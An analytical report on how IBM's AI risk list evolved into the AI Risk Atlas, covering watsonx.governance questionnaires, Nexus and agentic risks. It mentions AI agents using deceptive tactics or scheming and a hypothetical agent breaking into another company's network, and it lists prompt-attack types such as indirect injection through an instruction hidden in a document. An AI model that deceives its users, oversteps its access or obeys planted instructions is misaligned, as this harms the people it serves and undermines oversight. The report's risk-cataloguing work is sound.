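There is good evidence that this can happen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did labelling tasks with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which covers two studies of people judging AI output, concludes that it is hard to help reviewers who know that a system is usually right.

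But the results depend heavily on who the reviewers are. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of over-reliance and four without. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and good reason to hurry. The four without such evidence all used experts on tasks that suited their field.

*(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) argues for oversight in social science. Three experts assessed 280 AI-assisted research runs without knowing which set-up had produced each one. In the supervised set-up, a human investigator could refuse to approve a flawed study, and the researchers counted this as a success. That makes sense if the aim is to prevent bad research from being published. A company would also want to know how much good work its reviewers rejected and how long the checks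 took.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human overseers to remain aware that they may rely too much on a system's output. Awareness is unlikely to be enough if correcting a mistake is tedious. The Board would have given better advice by telling companies to choose reviewers who know the subject, give them enough time, and make it easy to reject an answer.

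### IBM's products on the list

Two of the nine measures, consulting and Enterprise Design Thinking, are identified as IBM offerings, and the mitigation pages name no other company's tools. IBM also announced a plan to add factsheets to its paid software during 2021 (Dobrin, 2020), and its *AI Factsheets* is now available as part of watsonx.governance or as a separate service.

The measures may still be useful, and a company can try some of them without buying anything from IBM. The FairReprogram researchers published their code, and the healthcare organisation in the factsheet study used public instructions. A company can also run an ethics review or have experts check output. But because the Board gives no test results, a customer cannot tell from the paper whether IBM's paid products would work better than these cheaper options.

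## How the list became the AI Risk Atlas, 2024 to 2026

The AI Risk Atlas puts the Board's list online, with a separate page for each risk. Bagehorn and colleagues describe IBM's three aims: to provide a single source of information on known AI risks, so that people would use the same words for them; to find opportunities to measure and reduce the newer risks; and to help companies work out which risks matter for a particular use. The Board's paper had started on the first aim. IBM has pursued the other two mainly through software that takes its definitions from the Atlas.

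### When the Atlas appeared

IBM probably launched the Atlas in late 2023 or early 2024, but no exact date was found. Vejsbjerg, Nair and colleagues (2026), who work at IBM Research, cite it as a 2023 work in *Risk Atlas Nexus*, but a citation year is weak evidence for the launch date of a web page that IBM keeps changing. IBM Research slides from 17 January 2024 already linked to an online atlas, and IBM directed readers to the AI Risk Atlas when it announced the paper on 22 February.

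The first dated change came on 5 March 2024. According to IBM's *What's new for watsonx as a Service*, the update added new examples, clearer definitions and a category of "non-technical" risks, covering governance, legal compliance and effects on society. The Board's paper already discussed these subjects under "challenges". IBM (2024) did not announce the same category for the risk library in its commercial software, watsonx.governance, until December. Before then, customers would probably not have found human exploitation or unclear legal accountability in the built-in library.

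### From 49 risks to 95

The July 2025 revision of the paper by Bagehorn and colleagues has the fullest count of the risks in the Atlas. The table compares that count with the Board's 2024 list. IBM later used "specific" in place of "new".

| Category | 2024 paper | July 2025 | Traditional | Amplified | Specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 14 | 16 | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Inference | 5 | 18 | 0 | 5 | 13 |
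| Output | 17 | 21 | 1 | 7 | 13 |
| Non-technical | 13 | 18 | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Agentic | – | 22 | 0 | 17 | 5 |
| Total | 49 | 95 | 11 | 48 | 36 |

The list nearly doubled, but IBM did not discover 46 unknown dangers. Twenty-two of the additions concern AI agents, and nine come from dividing up a single entry. The Board had covered prompt-based attacks in one entry with four kinds: injection, leaking, jailbreaking and priming. IBM gave each its own entry and added six more:

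- **Direct instructions** simply ask the model for something it should refuse.
- **Indirect instructions** reach the model through outside material, such as a website.
- **Social hacking** uses role-play or a hypothetical scenario to persuade the model.
- **Context overload** fills the prompt with excessive text, such as a long series of examples.
- **Specialised tokens** are strings, often designed by an algorithm, that exploit a weakness in the model.
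- **Encoded interactions** use odd spelling, spacing or formatting.

The finer division is useful because the attacks need different defences. The parliamentary library could limit direct attacks by controlling who uses its model, but that would not stop an instruction hidden in a bill, because an authorised clerk could paste in the bill without knowing the instruction was there. However, IBM also kept prompt injection as a general entry alongside its subtypes, so the total includes some attacks twice.

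IBM also added three risks about testing. A company may choose the wrong metric, test on inputs unlike those in actual use, or use testers with too narrow a range of expertise. The library would make all three mistakes if it counted spelling errors instead of missing clauses, tested only on short bills, and had only software engineers check the summaries. The Board had recommended reviews and factsheets without warning that the tests behind them might be poor, so these entries fill a gap.

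### What IBM relabelled

"Specific" is a better label than "new", because no risk stays new. IBM also reclassified the exposure of personal information, unclear legal accountability and retraining on bad output, which the paper listed as new risks and the Atlas lists as amplified ones. These changes are reasonable, because organisations leaked personal data and argued over responsibility long before foundation models existed.

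Other labels are harder to explain. On 7 February 2025 the online Atlas classed nonconsensual use (imitating people through deepfakes) as amplified. Five months later Bagehorn and colleagues classed it as specific. Neither version gives a reason, so a company that organised its controls by label would have to reclassify those for this risk without knowing why. Data poisoning is still labelled traditional, despite the evidence that large models are no safer from it than small ones.

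IBM fixed one of the paper's contradictions. The Board had used "decision bias" for both the model's decisions and decisions that people make with its help, but the term now covers only the model's decisions. The Board's definition of "impact on human agency" had also overlapped with a separate entry on disinformation. The July 2025 text replaces that definition with one about AI agents, in almost the same words as an entry in the agentic category. This looks like an editing mistake, and it means that the 95 entries describe at most 94 different risks.

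The reasons for concern changed more than the labels. In the Board's paper, most of them mentioned fines or damage to reputation. The entry on jailbreaking still mentioned fines in the March 2025 version, but by July no entry did. Two entries still refer to reputational harm in general, and a third to the reputation of a person imitated in a deepfake. These changes answer much of Stephen Downes's complaint that the list measured harm by its effect on corporations. The entry on dangerous use is still weak. It now explains that training data may include information on how to harm people, but it still doesn't mention the victims.

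IBM kept the label "hallucination" but moved the risk from value alignment, where the Board had put it with toxic output and dangerous advice, to robustness. The new group makes more sense, because a model that invents a clause is usually failing at its task rather than following bad values.

The Atlas defines hallucination as content that is inaccurate or untruthful "with respect to the model's training data or input". A summary of a bill that invents a clause therefore counts as a hallucination, but one that accurately repeats a false figure from the bill does not. A library that also wanted its summaries to be true would need a further check.

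### Risks from AI agents

The Board published a paper on AI agents in March 2025, and IBM added agentic risks to the Atlas soon afterwards. The entry on misaligned actions was online by 27 May. On 26 June IBM added the agentic risks and a procedure for approving new agents to watsonx.governance.

An agent can do harm without anyone acting on its output. Suppose the library's model can now search a database of bills, update records and send emails. If it enters the wrong committee in an email command, a confidential summary goes to the wrong people before a lawyer has read it. The Atlas calls this "function calling hallucination" and labels it specific to agents. The other four risks with that label are redundant actions, attacks on the outside tools an agent uses, sharing confidential information with those tools, and results that nobody can reproduce because an outside service has changed.

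IBM labels the other 17 risks as amplified. Most are agent versions of older entries, including over-reliance, job losses and lack of transparency. The effect on human dignity, meaning the loss of self-worth that workers may feel if they think an agent does their job better, has no close equivalent in the 2024 list.

The most important addition is "misaligned actions", because the 2024 list had no entry for a model that pursues aims of its own. IBM's *Misaligned actions risk for AI* gives five ways in which an agent's actions can conflict with human values or policies:

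- The agent applies a goal it has learned to a situation where the goal does not fit.
- Someone uses the agent for a purpose beyond its intended use.
- The agent selects tools or resources in a biased way.
- The agent uses deceptive tactics, having developed a capacity for "scheming" from its instructions in a particular context.
- The agent compromises its values in order to work with another agent or tool.

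The entry is too broad to be much practical help. A company can limit unintended uses with access rules and staff training, but these would do little about an agent that deceives its users. Detecting deception requires testing the agent itself, for example by checking whether it behaves differently when given signs that nobody is watching. The entry includes no tests, and its only explanation of the concern is that misaligned actions "can adversely impact or harm people".

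The label "amplified by agentic AI" is also odd. It correctly implies that the risk existed before agents, but the Atlas has no corresponding entry for models that are not agents, so a company assessing an ordinary chatbot would still not find misalignment on the list.

Some possible accidents also fit the agentic category poorly. Suppose a company asks an agent to attack a simulated network as a security test, but a misconfiguration connects the agent to the internet and it breaks into another company's system. The general definition of misaligned actions would cover this case, but none of the five examples describes it well. The security entries mostly concern attackers who take over an agent or its tools, rather than agents that break into other systems.

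### From a questionnaire to a risk profile

A list of 95 risks is too long for most projects to consider in full, so IBM uses questionnaires in watsonx.governance to shorten it. Cassagnol and Hind describe three in *IBM enhances the capabilities of watsonx.governance*, covering a proposed use, a model, and the combination of the two. The questionnaire about the use might identify confidential data in prompts, and the one about the model might identify bias in the training data. Hallucination belongs in the combined questionnaire because how much it matters depends on both the model and the task.

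For the library, the process would work like this:

1. Staff answer questions about the planned summaries and the model.
2. The software copies the risks that may apply into the project's record.
3. The person responsible for the project assesses each risk twice, first without any safeguards and then with them. Hallucination might be a high risk at first and a moderate one if a lawyer checks every summary.
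4. The results form a risk profile, which managers use to decide whether the project may go ahead.

The software keeps the profile as part of the project's audit trail. Heather Gentile, who worked on the Board's paper, says in IBM's account that the questionnaire also helps users decide what to monitor and how often. Since June 2024, a separate questionnaire has helped customers find out whether the EU's AI Act applies to a project and which of the Act's risk categories it falls into.

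This is a clear improvement on the paper, which left companies to find the relevant entries themselves. It also gives them a record of the risks they considered and rejected. But the profile is accurate only if the answers are. A project owner who wants approval has a reason to overstate the safeguards, and the software cannot check whether the lawyer reads every summary.

IBM has extended the method to agents. Its questionnaire for new agents dates from 12 December 2025, according to a later edition of *What's new for watsonx as a Service*. The questionnaire covers an agent's behaviour and the training of its underlying model, regardless of how the agent will be used. That is enough for a first check, but a company would also need to assess each use, because an agent that can only read bills is much safer than the same agent with permission to change them.

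### Scoring the models

The questionnaires collect people's judgements, and IBM's Model Risk Evaluation Engine adds measurements by testing language models from IBM or other suppliers. It scores each model on a set of risk groups from the Atlas, so customers can compare models before choosing one. Customers can also add their own risks, test data and scoring methods, and can save the results in watsonx.governance or export them as a PDF.

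This partly answers the criticism that IBM's list was only a glossary. However, Cassagnol and Hind do not publish scores for any model, and they leave each company to decide what score should rule a model out, based on its tolerance for risk.

The Atlas's entries on testing explain why customers should be careful with the scores. A model that rarely makes things up when answering general questions may often do so when summarising a 200-page bill. The library would learn more by adding its own bills to the test data, which the engine allows, than by comparing standard scores.

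### Nexus

AI Atlas Nexus, first called Risk Atlas Nexus, is a free, open-source set of tools that helps companies work with different lists of AI risks. There are now many such lists, including IBM's, and they use different names for the same things. For example, "hallucination" in the Atlas is what the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls "confabulation". Without the tools, a company that has organised its records by one list would have to match them to another by hand.

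Nexus stores the lists in a knowledge graph, a database that records how items are connected. The sources named in IBM's *Concepts* include the MIT AI Risk Repository and lists from NIST and OWASP. A November 2025 run in IBM's *AI Atlas Nexus Quickstart* loaded 556 risks. Many of these overlap, and the graph is meant to connect similar entries from different lists.

Vejsbjerg and colleagues demonstrate the system with a medical chatbot that assesses patients' symptoms and gives advice:

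1. The user describes the chatbot in ordinary language, then chooses a list of risks and a language model to act as judge.
2. The judge reasons through the description and selects the risks that seem relevant. In the example, these include data privacy and confabulation.
3. The user reviews the selection and opens an entry, such as confabulation.
4. Nexus shows the definition, related risks from other lists, possible safeguards and tests.
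5. The user downloads the results to discuss with colleagues or pass on to developers.

Some safeguards are recommended actions for people to carry out, which IBM took from NIST's guidance. Others are detectors, such as Granite Guardian, an IBM model that screens the prompts and answers of other models. In December 2025 IBM extended the Granite Guardian filter in watsonx.governance to check whether answers are faithful to their source and whether an agent has made up a tool command. Both forms of hallucination in the Atlas therefore have a matching filter. Filters on a model's output cannot detect some other risks, such as underpayment of the people who labelled its training data.

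The most obvious gap in the Board's paper was the lack of such links, since it never matched its nine measures to its 49 risks. But a link in the graph does not show that a safeguard works, and related risks are not always equivalent. For example, the Atlas links hallucination to overreliance, but filtering out false statements would not make users more sceptical.

There is little published evidence on how well Nexus works. Vejsbjerg and colleagues report more than 5,700 visits to the online demonstration, positive informal feedback and strong interest from customers, but not how often the judge selects the right risks. A useful test would be to give experts and the judge the same descriptions and count the risks each missed. Omissions matter more than false alarms because a reviewer can easily delete an irrelevant risk but may never think of one the judge left out.

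IBM is also automating later stages of the work. GAF-Guard, a group of AI agents built on Nexus, identifies the risks of a proposed use and then sets up monitors for the finished system. Bagehorn and colleagues still consider human oversight and manual checks essential for compliance. This seems wise because the agents are subject to many of the same risks they check for.

### How the Atlas compares with other lists

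Bagehorn and colleagues say that many of IBM's business customers have used the Atlas, but they give no number and do not report whether it prevented any harm. In one outside assessment, Galdon Clavell and colleagues at Eticas praise the Atlas as operational, meaning that companies can put it to work, but argue that sorting risks by stage, such as training or output, fits regulation poorly.

They have a point, because the EU's AI Act sorts systems mainly by what people use them for. A model that ranks job applicants and one that recommends films may both produce biased output. The Atlas would put that bias in the same place for both, but the Act is much stricter about the model that ranks applicants. IBM has a separate questionnaire on the Act that addresses this for its software customers, but the public list gives readers no such help. Sorting by stage does help engineers see where in a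 system to look for the problem.

The MIT AI Risk Repository classifies risks by cause and intent, so it would handle some entries better than the Atlas does. It would separate two different problems that the Atlas groups under "misaligned actions": a person who uses an agent for the wrong purpose and an agent that deceives people. The Atlas is easier to use as a working list because it gives one definition and one reason for concern per risk. Companies can combine the two, since Nexus includes both.

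IBM's descriptions of the Atlas are inconsistent. In March 2026, its Nexus documentation still described four categories and left out agentic risks, nine months after IBM added them to watsonx.governance. The latest full count found, 95, dates from July 2025 and may be out of date.
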